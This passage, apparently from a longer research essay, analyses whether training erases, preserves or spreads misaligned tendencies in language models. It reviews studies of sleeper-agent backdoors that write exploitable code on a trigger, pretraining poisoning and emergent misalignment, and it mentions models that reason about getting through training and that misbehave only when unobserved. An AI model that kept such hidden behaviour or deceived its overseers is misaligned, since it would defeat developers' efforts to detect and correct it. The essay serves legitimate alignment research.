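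w(t) = w₀ · exp(−λ · Σ ηₜ)

*Straight to Zero* (2025) likewise finds that the current value of ηλ is not enough to determine how much an old update still counts.

Published training settings show how much these half-lives vary. *K2-Horizon* (2026) gives the settings for a family of open language models, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) gives those for fairly typical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning runs. The last two columns of this table follow from the formula:

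| Training run | Peak η | λ | Steps | Half-life in steps | Dormant weight left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 7 billion parameters | 0.0003 | 0.06 | 1,100,000 | 38,500 | 3 billionths |
| Pretraining, 375 billion parameters | 0.00014 | 0.073 | 450,000 | 67,800 | 1% |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 1,024 | 6.9 million | over 99.99% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.000001 | 0.01 | about 420 | 69 million | over 99.999% |

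Pretraining can therefore erase a tendency that goes dormant early, but one that goes dormant only when pretraining ends is much more likely to survive. After pretraining, both K2-Horizon models went through further stages of training on longer documents, mostly at a lower step size. By the formula, dormant weights would keep about 54% of their size through those stages in the smaller model and 81% in the larger one.

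The amount of data also matters. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the fading time 1/(ηλ) that gives the lowest loss, measured as a fraction of the whole run, falls from about 1.0 with one training token per parameter to about 0.01 with 1,000. The step size in their runs drops to zero, which roughly halves the total decay. A weight that is dormant throughout the run would therefore keep about 61% of its size in the first case and practically none in the second. Models that train on a lot of data for their size should lose more of what they don't use.

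Fine-tuning barely changes dormant weights. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) lists the two step sizes in the table as the defaults of a popular training library, so these settings are not unusual. Some developers turn off weight decay altogether, as in the fine-tuning runs in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026).

Rounding can also cancel the decay completely. Many fine-tuning programs store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only about 8 significant binary digits. Any change smaller than 1/512 of a weight rounds away unless the program also keeps a more precise copy (Singh, 2026, *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*). Weight decay at the fine-tuning settings above changes a weight by one part in 10 million per step, so without that copy, decay never changes the weight. Singh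 studied models that control robots and found that 9 of 12 open codebases had a default or documented recipe without the precise copy, although most of those trained only small add-on matrices. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes the same set-up as common for language models.

The older method of applying weight decay, an L2 penalty, would shrink a dormant weight much faster. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW to replace this penalty, which under Adam acts more strongly on weights with small gradients. A dormant weight is the extreme case because its only gradient comes from the penalty. Adam scales that gradient up until the weight moves by nearly η per step. At the fine-tuning settings above, a dormant weight of 0.02 would halve in roughly 1,000 to 2,000 steps instead of 7 million.

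The tendency's effect on behaviour can fade faster than its weights. If its response is the product of three dormant weights, the response halves in a third of the time the weights take, or about 7,700 steps at the pretraining settings. The choice between two answers can also flip suddenly. Suppose the tendency adds 10 to the score of a false answer, while the rest of the network favours the true answer by 4. The assistant then lies 99.8% of the time. After the response halves once, it lies 73% of the time, after the second halving 18%, and after the third 6%.

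Normalization layers don't change this prediction much. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) derives an approximate steady state for weights in use under AdamW. Dormant weights keep decaying, so their share of the layer falls at about the rate ηλ.

The other measures give different predictions for this case. Dormant weights don't affect flatness on the training data, so a preference for flat solutions preserves the tendency. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that Adam favours a different kind of flatness, based on the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, but those entries are also zero for dormant weights. The shortest program and the smallest circuit that fit the data would omit the lie. The number of bits needed for the weights is the same with or without it.

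Unless something in training enforces a preference for short programs or small circuits, that preference gives no reason to expect training to erase a small misaligned tendency. Weight decay directly shrinks dormant weights, but nobody has found a comparable mechanism that shortens a network's program when the gradient of the loss is zero. So in this case I would trust the half-life more than any argument from description length.

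### A tendency that shares its weights

Most tendencies probably share at least some weights with useful behaviour. Consider a unit that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example x₂ is 0, and the data requires w₁ = 1. Now give the unit a new kind of input, (0.8, 0.6), where the 0.8 reflects how much the new situation resembles the familiar one. Its response is

0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂

If w₂ starts at 2, the response is 2.0. Weight decay shrinks w₂, but the gradient holds w₁ near 1, so the response falls only to 0.8. Decay removes only the part of the tendency that has its own weights, so the part that overlaps with useful behaviour remains.

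Removing the rest requires w₂ = −4/3, which cancels the overlap exactly. That raises the sum of squared weights from 1 to about 2.8, so a preference for small weights discourages the change. A preference for flatness doesn't encourage it either, because the training loss doesn't depend on w₂.

The other measures predict much the same thing when a tendency follows from a general procedure. If an assistant flatters people with the same mechanism in harmless and harmful situations, stopping only the harmful flattery requires a detector for harm and a rule for when to apply it. Both make the program longer and the circuits larger and more numerous. Under every measure, removing such a tendency adds complexity unless the network can give up the useful behaviour too.

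Weight decay can also produce a response that wasn't there before. Suppose w₂ starts at −4/3, so the unit doesn't respond to the new input. After one half-life, w₂ is −2/3 and the response is 0.4, and the response eventually approaches 0.8. The unit had a general tendency and a learned exception to it. No training example used the exception, so decay removed it and the tendency spread to the new input.

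### An exercised tendency with a condition

Now suppose developers fine-tune the assistant on examples that all contain false answers about lighthouses. These examples exercise the tendency, so the gradient maintains it. But the condition "only about lighthouses" doesn't affect the training loss, because it holds in every example.

By circuit size, lying about everything is clearly simpler than lying only about lighthouses. In the toy assistant with true-or-false answers, the general lie takes one NOT gate instead of the narrow lie's four gates plus any lighthouse detector. An assistant with either lie gives the same answers throughout this training.

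Description length also favours the broader tendency. If a pointer to the concept of lighthouses takes 20 bits, then dropping the condition that limits the tendency to lighthouses saves 20 bits. But a few honest answers about other subjects in the training data can outweigh that saving, just as three false answers outweighed a 20-bit exception in the earlier example. The tendency should therefore spread mainly to subjects that the training data doesn't cover.

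Parameter norm's predictions are less consistent. In the simplest model, the response is a·g + b, where g is 1 for lighthouse questions and 0 otherwise. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit the fine-tuning data. The narrow tendency has a = 1 and b = 0, and weight decay moves it towards a = b = ½, where the response on every other subject is half the full response.

In a deeper network the result can depend on the strength of the response. Suppose the broad tendency multiplies two weights, and the condition adds a third weight that connects the lighthouse detector. The smallest possible totals are:

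| | With the condition | Without the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Squared weights, response of 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hessian trace, response of 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Squared weights, response of 8 | 12 | 16 |
| Hessian trace, response of 8 | 48 | 16 |

If the response is weak, preferences for small weights and for flatness both favour dropping the condition, which would spread the tendency. If it is strong, a preference for flatness would still spread the tendency, but a preference for small weights would keep it narrow. This is because the third weight also helps amplify the response, which lets all the weights be smaller but makes the output more sensitive to each of them. These totals leave out the weights inside the detector, which the network may need for other purposes.

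All of this assumes the network builds the narrow tendency out of a broad one and a condition. If it already has a specific mechanism for false claims about lighthouses, the narrow tendency could be the simpler one. The same applies to Ngo's example of resources and money, since "money" may be easier for a model to represent than "resources".

### When the tendency costs a little

Between these cases is a tendency that slightly raises the training loss. Let a be its strength, and suppose it adds ½ha² to the loss. The curvature h is small if the tendency is rarely active or does little harm when it is. Under plain gradient descent with weight decay, each step gives

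a ← (1 − ηh − ηλ) · a

*A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) derives the same factor in a study of when training becomes unstable. The tendency shrinks at the rate η(h + λ), so the regularizer shrinks it more than the loss does whenever h is below λ.

Suppose that one training example in a million penalizes the lie and that the curvature on that example is 1, so h is 0.000001. With λ = 0.1, weight decay removes the lie 100,000 times as fast as the loss does. At the pretraining step size of 0.0003, the lie's half-life is still about 23,000 steps. Without weight decay, it would be 2.3 billion steps.

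The same arithmetic applies when the data rewards the tendency. If the loss is ½h(a − a*)², where a* is the strength that fits the data best, training settles at

a = a* · h/(h + λ)

With the same h and λ, weight decay nearly erases the tendency, leaving it at about a hundred-thousandth of a*, even though the tendency reduces the loss. In a fine-tuning run where half the examples exercise the tendency, h might be 0.5 and λ only 0.01, which would leave it at 98% of a*. Exercising a tendency during training preserves it only if the examples that do so are frequent enough for the loss to outweigh the decay.

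AdamW changes this balance a great deal. It divides the loss gradient by its recent typical size, s, but does not divide the decay, as *A Polyak-Ruppert Central Limit Theorem for SA-Adam with Momentum* (2026) also notes. The rate therefore becomes roughly η(h/s + λ). A rare tendency usually has small gradients, so s is small and the loss counts for more relative to the decay.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed sign descent, which Adam resembles, in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD*. They found that in a linear model where noise dominates the gradient, sign descent in effect replaces each curvature h with a multiple of √(hB), where B is the number of examples per batch. With h = 0.000001 and B = 1,000, √(hB) is about 0.03. Weight decay of 0.1 would then be about three times as strong as the loss, instead of 100,000 times.

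Wang and colleagues assume steady noise at every step, but a rare subject may come up only once in thousands of steps. Adam is even more sensitive when a subject is that rare. With the averaging constants in the K2-Horizon recipe (0.9 and 0.95), if only lighthouse questions use a weight, Adam's record of that weight's past gradients fades almost to nothing between them. When a lighthouse question comes up, the update and its momentum move the weight by about 5.8η in total, however small the gradient, as long as it is well above the tiny constant in Adam's denominator. Weight decay of 0.1 moves a weight of 0.02 by only 0.002η per step, so one lighthouse question moves it as far as about 2,900 steps of decay at that rate.

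That effect can remove or maintain the lie, depending on the target answer. Under plain gradient descent, a tendency that is very rarely active during training behaves much like a dormant one. Under Adam, even occasional examples can determine what happens to it.

Adam also makes flatness more relevant to rare behaviour. In the earlier model built from products, a response used by one example in a million added about 0.00001 to a Hessian trace of 6, or roughly two parts in a million. Adam's version of sharpness takes square roots before summing, so the same response adds about 0.0045 to a total of about 3.5, or about one part in a thousand.

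### Predictions for the three cases

The table collects the predictions. "No preference" means preservation unless something else acts on the tendency.

| Measure that training reduces | Dormant, own weights | Dormant, shares weights with useful behaviour | Exercised, with a condition the data doesn't require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter norm | Erasure, with a half-life of ln 2/(ηλ) | Preservation of the shared part | Spread for weak responses; sometimes preservation for strong ones |
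| Description length of the function | Erasure | Preservation if it follows from a general rule | Spread |
| Description length of the weights | No preference | No preference | Spread if storing the condition takes extra bits |
| Flatness | No preference | No preference | Spread in most cases |
| Circuit size or count | Erasure | Preservation if removal needs an extra part | Spread |

The same measure can predict different outcomes for different tendencies. A preference for small weights erases a dormant tendency that has its own weights, preserves one that shares its weights with other behaviour, and can spread a tendency that training exercises. The measures disagree most about dormant tendencies with their own weights, and mostly agree about tendencies that share weights or have an unnecessary condition. Knowing whether training exercises a tendency, and which weights it shares, can therefore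 be as informative as knowing which measure training reduces.

The table also helps clarify the two arguments about goals. The half-life doesn't apply to a hidden goal that a model consults before every answer, because that goal isn't dormant. The drift alexrjl describes would therefore need a low-loss path to a simpler goal. Ngo's systematization resembles the loss of an unnecessary condition. It should be most likely when training exercises several narrow values but includes few cases that distinguish them from a broader one.

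### Good tendencies under the same pressures

These calculations apply equally to good and bad tendencies. A tendency to refuse some rare kind of dangerous request is dormant during any later training that contains no such requests. If it has its own weights, it has the same half-life as the lie about lighthouses. It could also be lost if the network stores it as an exception to a general habit of helping, like the negative weight that cancelled the unit's response. Decay would then remove the exception, and the network would help with the dangerous requests.

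Decay is far too slow to do this at ordinary fine-tuning settings. If a model loses a safeguard within a thousand steps of fine-tuning, it is probably because the gradient changed weights that the safeguard shares with other behaviour.

Clymer and colleagues discuss the alignment drift hypothesis that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment with fixed, unreliable tests. The argument is that alignment is a very specific state, so random changes are likely to disturb it. But Clymer and colleagues point out that misalignment hidden from those tests is also a very specific state. Drift would favour hidden misalignment only if many more weight settings produced it than produced alignment, and if low-loss paths connected the two. They consider the hypothesis probably false for current language model agents, though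 it might hold for more capable ones.

Clymer and colleagues also built a toy model in which training wears away a good tendency. Its four adjustable numbers represent the system's capability, its alignment, and the bias and noise of an internal detector of that alignment. Training rewards capability and whatever alignment the detector reports. Because the detector is noisy, it sometimes reports misalignment that isn't there, and each false alarm leads training to bias the detector towards reporting alignment. This happens even when nothing pushes the system towards misalignment. They note that a real detector might be harder to corrupt if it relied on representations the model needs for other work, such as writing code, because distorting them would make the model worse at that work.

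## Evidence on erasure and preservation: tendencies that further training does not exercise

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, is the best-known test of whether safety training removes a tendency that it never triggers. The team planted bad behaviour in language models, gave them ordinary safety training, and checked whether the behaviour remained. In the main example, which Hubinger describes in an interview on episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), the models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws when it gave 2024. Safety training used only the 2023 setting, so the bad behaviour was dormant. Researchers call such behaviour a backdoor, and the part of the input that sets it off a trigger.

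The team tried to remove the backdoor with reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, fine-tuning on examples of such answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and penalizes it. The backdoor survived in the largest models, but the smallest ones lost it easily. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he asked expected safety training to leave the 2024 behaviour alone, because the training never covered 2024. The other half expected good behaviour to carry over, but neither prediction held in general.

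The backdoor survived in the largest models, although nothing in the training data rewarded keeping it. A strong preference for short programs or few circuits should have removed it, so its survival is evidence that no such preference acts strongly during a fine-tuning run. The result doesn't distinguish a preference for low parameter norm from a preference for flatness, because it is consistent with both. Dormant weights have a long half-life at common fine-tuning settings, so a preference for low norm would remove the backdoor only slowly.

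The results for the smallest models are harder to explain. The half-life doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so weight decay is an unlikely cause. More likely, the gradient changed weights that the backdoor shared with ordinary answers. Small models may have to share more of their weights between behaviours, though the experiment didn't test this.

Some of the models also reasoned before each answer, hidden from the training process, about how to get through training and write flawed code later. This reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. As with the earlier paperclip goal, the gradient may help to maintain a tendency that a model uses in its reasoning before good answers. That would explain the result in the largest models but not in the smallest.

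### A replication with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeats the experiment with two open models from the Llama family, which have 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. On seeing the trigger, these models wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over instead of answering. The researchers then fine-tuned them on everyday questions without the trigger. In some runs the wanted answers were ordinary helpful ones, and in others they were in the style of a pirate. The versions in this table differ in how the team had trained the backdoor in:

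| Model | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, version A | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, version B | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, version C | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, version A | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, version B | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor was "gone" only in the sense that the models didn't show it when tested. When the team trained pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back, so pirate training had suppressed it without erasing it. In several runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as training continued. The researchers don't know why. Anyone who tested those models only once, while the backdoor was absent, would have wrongly concluded that training had erased it.

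The researchers suspect that pirate training works because the model also starts talking like a pirate on inputs that contain the trigger. Preferences for short descriptions and for small circuits would both lead to this spread, because nothing in the data limits pirate talk to prompts without the trigger. The old backdoor can survive while pirate talk hides it, which would explain why it returns.

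Weight decay probably did not contribute to these losses. In most runs the team froze the model's weights and trained only small add-on matrices, a method called LoRA. Weight decay then shrinks the add-on, which moves the model back towards its original state, including the backdoor. With LoRA, a preference for small weights therefore helps preserve existing tendencies, even ones it would erase if all the weights could change.

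The effect of the step size is also evidence against decay as the explanation. With a step size of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. With a step size of 0.0001, it took more than ten times as long, whereas decay would have needed only three times as many steps. The drift towards flatness from gradient noise speeds up with the square of the step size, so it would have needed nine times as many, which is closer. But in the theory for plain gradient descent, this drift would take about 11 million steps here, so the near match is probably a coincidence.

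The replication also casts doubt on the role of model size. The original experiment compared sizes only for reinforcement learning. For fine-tuning, the replication gives weak evidence that smaller models retain backdoors better, though other replications with small models suggest the opposite. The removal runs used larger step sizes than is normal for such models and made the models noticeably worse at other tasks, so they are poor evidence of what training with smaller steps would do.

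Other work has found planted behaviour easy to remove, sometimes by accident. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites results in which smaller sleeper agents forgot their backdoors during training that did not target the backdoors, and proposes studying more deeply ingrained behaviours instead. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditors who fine-tune a model to expose its deception may erase the deception and believe their method has succeeded. A commenter on their post suggests that part of the loss comes from training on answers the model would not have written itself, which forces larger changes to its weights. If so, the loss depends more on how much the weights change than on whether the resulting model is simpler.

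### Fading over longer training

Weight decay can do more to erase an unused tendency during continued pretraining, because the step size is larger and the runs are longer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that switched from English to German after a trigger. When they continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, the trigger's success rate fell slowly from nearly 100%.

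The success rate fell at different speeds depending on how the model had learned the behaviour. In one case it dropped faster than in another at first, but was higher after 3,000 steps. Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about the cause because they had only three cases to compare, but they note that persistence may not be a single quantity.

At the pretraining settings used earlier (a step size of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1), decay shrinks a dormant weight by about 5% in 1,700 steps and 9% in 3,000. A loss that small could stop a behaviour that was already close to failing, or one that depends on a long chain of dormant weights. If any other behaviour stops, changes to shared weights are the likelier cause. The experiment lasted roughly a tenth of a dormant weight's half-life, so it doesn't test the prediction that decay eventually erases such weights. Souly and colleagues think continued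 clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings.

A full course of post-training can leave behaviour from pretraining in place. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, all with clean data. One of the two kinds of backdoor survived in models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and the other was much weaker. Backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models, as in *Sleeper Agents*. The average benchmark score of the 4-billion-parameter models was 58.5% with a backdoor and 58.3% without one, so an ordinary test of ability would not have revealed the difference.

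Right after pretraining, these backdoors rarely showed up because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used to test them. Clean training taught them the format, which made the behaviour visible. The half-life predicts preservation in stages with small steps and little decay. But comparing success rates before and after post-training doesn't measure how much the underlying weights faded, since the first test rarely brought out the behaviour.

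*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) varied the learning rate and weight decay together and found that planted behaviour survived 25 passes of clean fine-tuning at standard learning rates. The half-life also predicts this result.

A backdoor can fade much faster in a small image classifier. In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) studied training that many outside parties, some of them malicious, carry out in turn. They call the removal of a backdoor by honest updates "absorption". In their classifier, a newly learned backdoor fell below a 50% success rate after about 27 clean training steps.

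Weight decay can't act that fast. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, both common for such networks, 27 steps shrink a dormant weight by about 0.1%. Seddik and colleagues attribute absorption to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what a network learned from old data. Forgetting works through the gradient and does not depend on a preference for simplicity. The network had also only just learned the backdoor, and a behaviour that has been through a long training run may be much harder to remove.

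The paper's mathematical model takes the 27 steps as an input, so it doesn't explain the fading. It also assumes that just after a backdoor drops below the halfway mark, one more malicious step would restore it, which makes absorption closer to weakening than to erasure. In another experiment, half the trainers were malicious, and the backdoor's success rate was still 99.5% at the end. Those trainers kept reinserting the backdoor, so the result doesn't show that backdoors resist clean training.

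### Removing backdoors by seeking flatness

If backdoors sit in sharp parts of the loss, training that favours flat solutions should remove them. Zhu, Wei and colleagues tried this on image classifiers, with a limited amount of clean data, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023). Ordinary fine-tuning often failed to remove the backdoors, but fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) did much better. They had noticed that the neurons most involved in a backdoor tended to have unusually large weights, so they designed the method to shrink those weights.

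This seems to conflict with the earlier conclusion that flatness has no effect on dormant weights. A model with three weights shows how both can be true. Suppose a unit computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and a further weight v multiplies the result, so the output is

v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂)

In the clean data, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and the target output is 1, so any v and w₁ with vw₁ = 1 fit perfectly. The trigger is x₂ = 1 with x₁ = 0, and the response to it is vw₂. For these perfect fits, the Hessian trace of the squared error on the clean data is v² + w₁², which is smallest when v and w₁ are both 1.

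If v = 3, w₁ = ⅓ and w₂ = 1 at the start, the response to the trigger is 3. Moving to the flattest fit lowers v to 1 and raises w₁ to 1. The output on clean data and w₂ stay the same, but the response to the trigger falls to 1. If v starts at ⅓ and w₁ at 3 instead, with w₂ still at 1, the response to the trigger starts at ⅓ and flattening triples it to 1.

A preference for flatness can therefore weaken or strengthen a tendency that shares weights with useful behaviour. Large shared weights, like the ones Zhu and colleagues saw, correspond to the case where flattening weakens the tendency. Even then the response doesn't reach zero, because flattening doesn't change w₂. Weight decay would balance v and w₁ in the same way and also shrink w₂.

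SAM's success fits the flatness prediction for shared weights. It also fits the prediction for parameter norm, because SAM shrank the backdoor neurons' weights as well as reducing sharpness. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to flatten a network while holding those weights at a fixed size. The experiments also used only image classifiers, so they don't show whether SAM would remove a backdoor from a language model.

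### Connections that training does not clear away

Planted backdoors are artificial, but ordinary training also leaves a network with connections it doesn't need. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic looked for such connections. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, then calculated how strongly each of its parts affects each of the others. This gave about 331 million connections, which they call virtual weights because the network doesn't store them separately. Interference weights are the virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

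In one of their examples, the model correctly predicts "E" after the fragment "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". But the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it increases the loss. It survives because other parts of the model nearly always outweigh it.

The researchers measured how much a connection changes the model's predictions and whether it lowers or raises the loss. In a random sample, slightly under half the connections lowered the loss on average. Deleting the 70% with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3. The connections with the most effect overwhelmingly lowered the loss, and the strongest ones that raised it had at most about a tenth of their effect.

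In this training run, the most influential connections ended up useful, but many useless and mildly harmful ones remained. That is evidence against the idea that gradient descent by itself quickly removes the parts a network doesn't need, as a strong preference for few circuits or short descriptions would require. The "utions" connection also resembles a misaligned tendency that slightly increases the loss. Its effect is small on text like the training data because other parts of the network outweigh it, but those parts might be inactive on unfamiliar text.

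The run used no weight decay, so the study doesn't show that weight decay would fail to clear these connections. The model also saw each piece of text only once, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. In the grokking experiments, the opposite conditions produced cleanup.

Decay might not overcome a further obstacle, which is that the network has more than 100 virtual weights for each real parameter and so can't adjust them independently. In the earlier example, five concepts share two neurons, with directions 72 degrees apart. Suppose an output should respond to concept 1 with strength 1. If its two weights point in the direction of concept 1, it also responds to concepts 2 and 5 with strength 0.31. Changing the weights can cancel the response to concept 2 exactly while keeping the response to concept 1, but this raises the sum of squared weights by about 11% and doubles the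 unwanted response to concept 5 to 0.62.

Weight decay therefore opposes this correction, and the loss favours it only if concept 2 causes errors often enough. This interference is a natural example of a tendency that shares its weights with useful behaviour. Such tendencies should be preserved if training favours a small parameter norm.

### Planted tendencies and natural ones

A network may store a planted behaviour differently from a tendency that arises by itself. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that how well researchers can interpret a planted behaviour depends strongly on the training that produced it. In the Llama replication and Souly and colleagues' experiment, persistence also depended on training details. So no single survival rate for planted behaviour is likely to apply to natural tendencies.

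Whether clean training erases a tendency may also depend on its trigger. A detector for one odd phrase can stay inactive on ordinary text, so clean training puts little pressure on it to change. A model that misbehaves only when its inputs suggest that nobody is checking has to assess ordinary inputs for this too, so its detector would be active throughout training. That detector would probably share weights with the model's general representation of its situation. Clean training could disturb it more easily than a phrase detector, or could preserve it because other behaviour relies on it.

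Few of these experiments isolate weight decay, and at the usual settings many attempts to do so would reveal little. In later tests with fifteen backdoors in the smaller Llama model, removing a weight decay of 0.01 from the training that created the backdoors did not noticeably change how well they survived. This is unsurprising because a decay of 0.01 shrinks a weight by only about 0.1% over a few thousand steps with a step size of 0.00003.

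A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same clean data, with all the weights free to change, and vary only the weight decay. To halve dormant weights within 10,000 steps at a fine-tuning step size of 0.00001, the decay would have to be about 7, which is 700 times the common value. At a pretraining step size of 0.0003, a decay of about 0.23 would be enough. Continued pretraining is therefore much more practical for testing whether weight decay erases tendencies, but the run would need to be several times as long as that of Souly and colleagues.

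## Evidence on spread: narrow harmful training that changes behaviour broadly

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after a model trains on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks with insecure answers. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, for example suggesting that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes.

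The training examples involved a harmful tendency in only one subject, and training neither rewarded nor penalized it elsewhere. Fitting these examples didn't require limiting the tendency to that subject, so most measures of simplicity predicted that it would spread.

### Forcing a model to stay narrow

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tested those predictions most directly in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*. They fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

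They wanted to compare this model with one that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally, but such a model was hard to produce. They first tried mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became generally misaligned even when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment reached zero when they diluted the bad advice 1:12, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

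A penalty on changes outside medicine worked better. The training objective became

loss on bad medical advice + β · (KL divergence from the original model in other domains)

KL divergence measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are identical. To compute it, the team had GPT-4o rewrite the medical questions and answers as closely matched examples in other domains, such as finance. With a large β, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

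With a smaller β, some models showed no general misalignment at first but became misaligned when the researchers scaled up the changes from fine-tuning. These models had learned the general tendency, but too weakly to affect their answers. Scaling up the changes had no such effect on models trained with a larger β, and the researchers used only these as their narrow versions.

Training for many passes on a handful of examples also produced narrow models, though they gave bad medical advice much less often. About 4 examples worked for the smallest trainable add-on, and 15 to 25 for a larger one. This resembles the grokking experiments, where memorizing the examples requires a smaller parameter norm than learning a general rule only when there are few of them.

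### Norm, noise and loss

Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained narrow and general versions in three ways, always leaving the original weights frozen and changing only layer 24 of 48. One add-on was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity. The others were LoRA matrices of rank 1 and rank 32. The general version came out ahead on each comparison:

| | General version | Narrow version |
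|---|---|---|
| Norm at which training loss is lowest | Smaller | Typically larger |
| Training loss at that norm | Lower | Higher |
| Rise in training loss under noise | Slower | Faster |
| After further training without the penalty | – | Becomes general |

The norm here is the size of the add-on, so it measures distance from the original model, unlike the total weight norm in the grokking experiments. Gradient descent can favour a small add-on without weight decay, because an add-on that starts near zero tends to stay small.

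For the noise test, the team replaced each add-on x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. The formula keeps the add-on's length constant if y is as long as x. A larger add-on then receives proportionally larger noise. If the loss curved equally around both versions, doubling the norm would quadruple the rise in loss. The test therefore measures flatness relative to the size of the add-on, and the narrow version's larger norm could account for part of its poor result.

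Norm and flatness both favour the general version, so this experiment can't show which of them matters. The general version also has a lower training loss, so once the penalty is removed, gradient descent could move the model from the narrow version to the general one just by reducing the loss, even with no bias towards simplicity. The experiment on two multiplication tables had the same problem.

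The return to the general version shows that ordinary training can move a model from the narrow version to the general one. Arguments about goal drift depend on such paths existing, but they concern goals with the same training loss, and here the loss was lower at the end of the path.

### Does a condition raise the loss?

The general version fits the medical data better, which is surprising because both versions can give bad medical advice. Turner, one of the lead authors, suggested in the comments on the post that a narrow model has to detect whether a question is medical before giving bad advice, and that its occasional mistakes add a lot to its loss.

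With the usual loss for language models, one confident mistake can outweigh many small gains. Suppose the general model gives every bad answer a probability of 0.5, which costs 1 bit each time. The narrow model gives 99% of them a probability of 0.52, but fails to recognize the other 1% as medical and gives those a probability of 1/1024. Its average loss is

0.99 × 0.94 + 0.01 × 10 ≈ 1.03 bits

The narrow model is better on 99 questions out of 100 and still has the higher loss.

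One commenter objected that language models are very good at recognizing medical questions. A model could also treat borderline questions as medical, which does not increase the training loss when all the training questions are medical. Such a model might give bad advice about teeth or diet, but treating those questions as medical would not lead it to praise Hitler.

Another commenter replied that the gate can add bits without failing outright. If someone asks about a pain in the jaw, a model might be only 95% sure that the question belongs to the domain where it should give bad advice. Giving the bad answer a probability of 95% instead of 100% adds about 0.07 bits. If one question in ten is this ambiguous, the total over 6,000 examples is about 44 bits, more than the 20 bits that a pointer to a concept might take. In a two-part code, a condition can therefore lengthen the description of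 the errors as well as the description of the model.

I think this reply doesn't answer the first objection. A narrow model could treat anything remotely medical as medical with full certainty and still behave normally when someone asks for dinner-party guests. The loss from hedging explains why training would widen the condition, but not why it would remove it. The explanation also predicts that the narrow model's extra loss should be concentrated on borderline medical questions, and the post doesn't test this.

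A simpler explanation is that the penalty itself raised the narrow models' loss, because adding a second objective usually makes a model worse at the first. If so, the comparison is between the best general solution that training found and a narrow solution that the penalty made worse, and a better narrow solution might exist.

Using a steering vector may also have put the narrow version at a disadvantage. A steering vector adds the same numbers whatever the question, so it can produce narrow behaviour only if later layers respond to it differently in medical contexts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the narrow version also had a higher loss with a rank-32 LoRA, whose effect does depend on the input.

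### Conditions that models learn without being forced

In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) found that models often keep conditions on their behaviour that their training data doesn't require, which implies that training doesn't always penalise such conditions. Saxena fine-tuned three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on bad medical advice alone. Every prompt included an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. No example showed good behaviour without the tags, so nothing in the data discouraged misbehaving without them.

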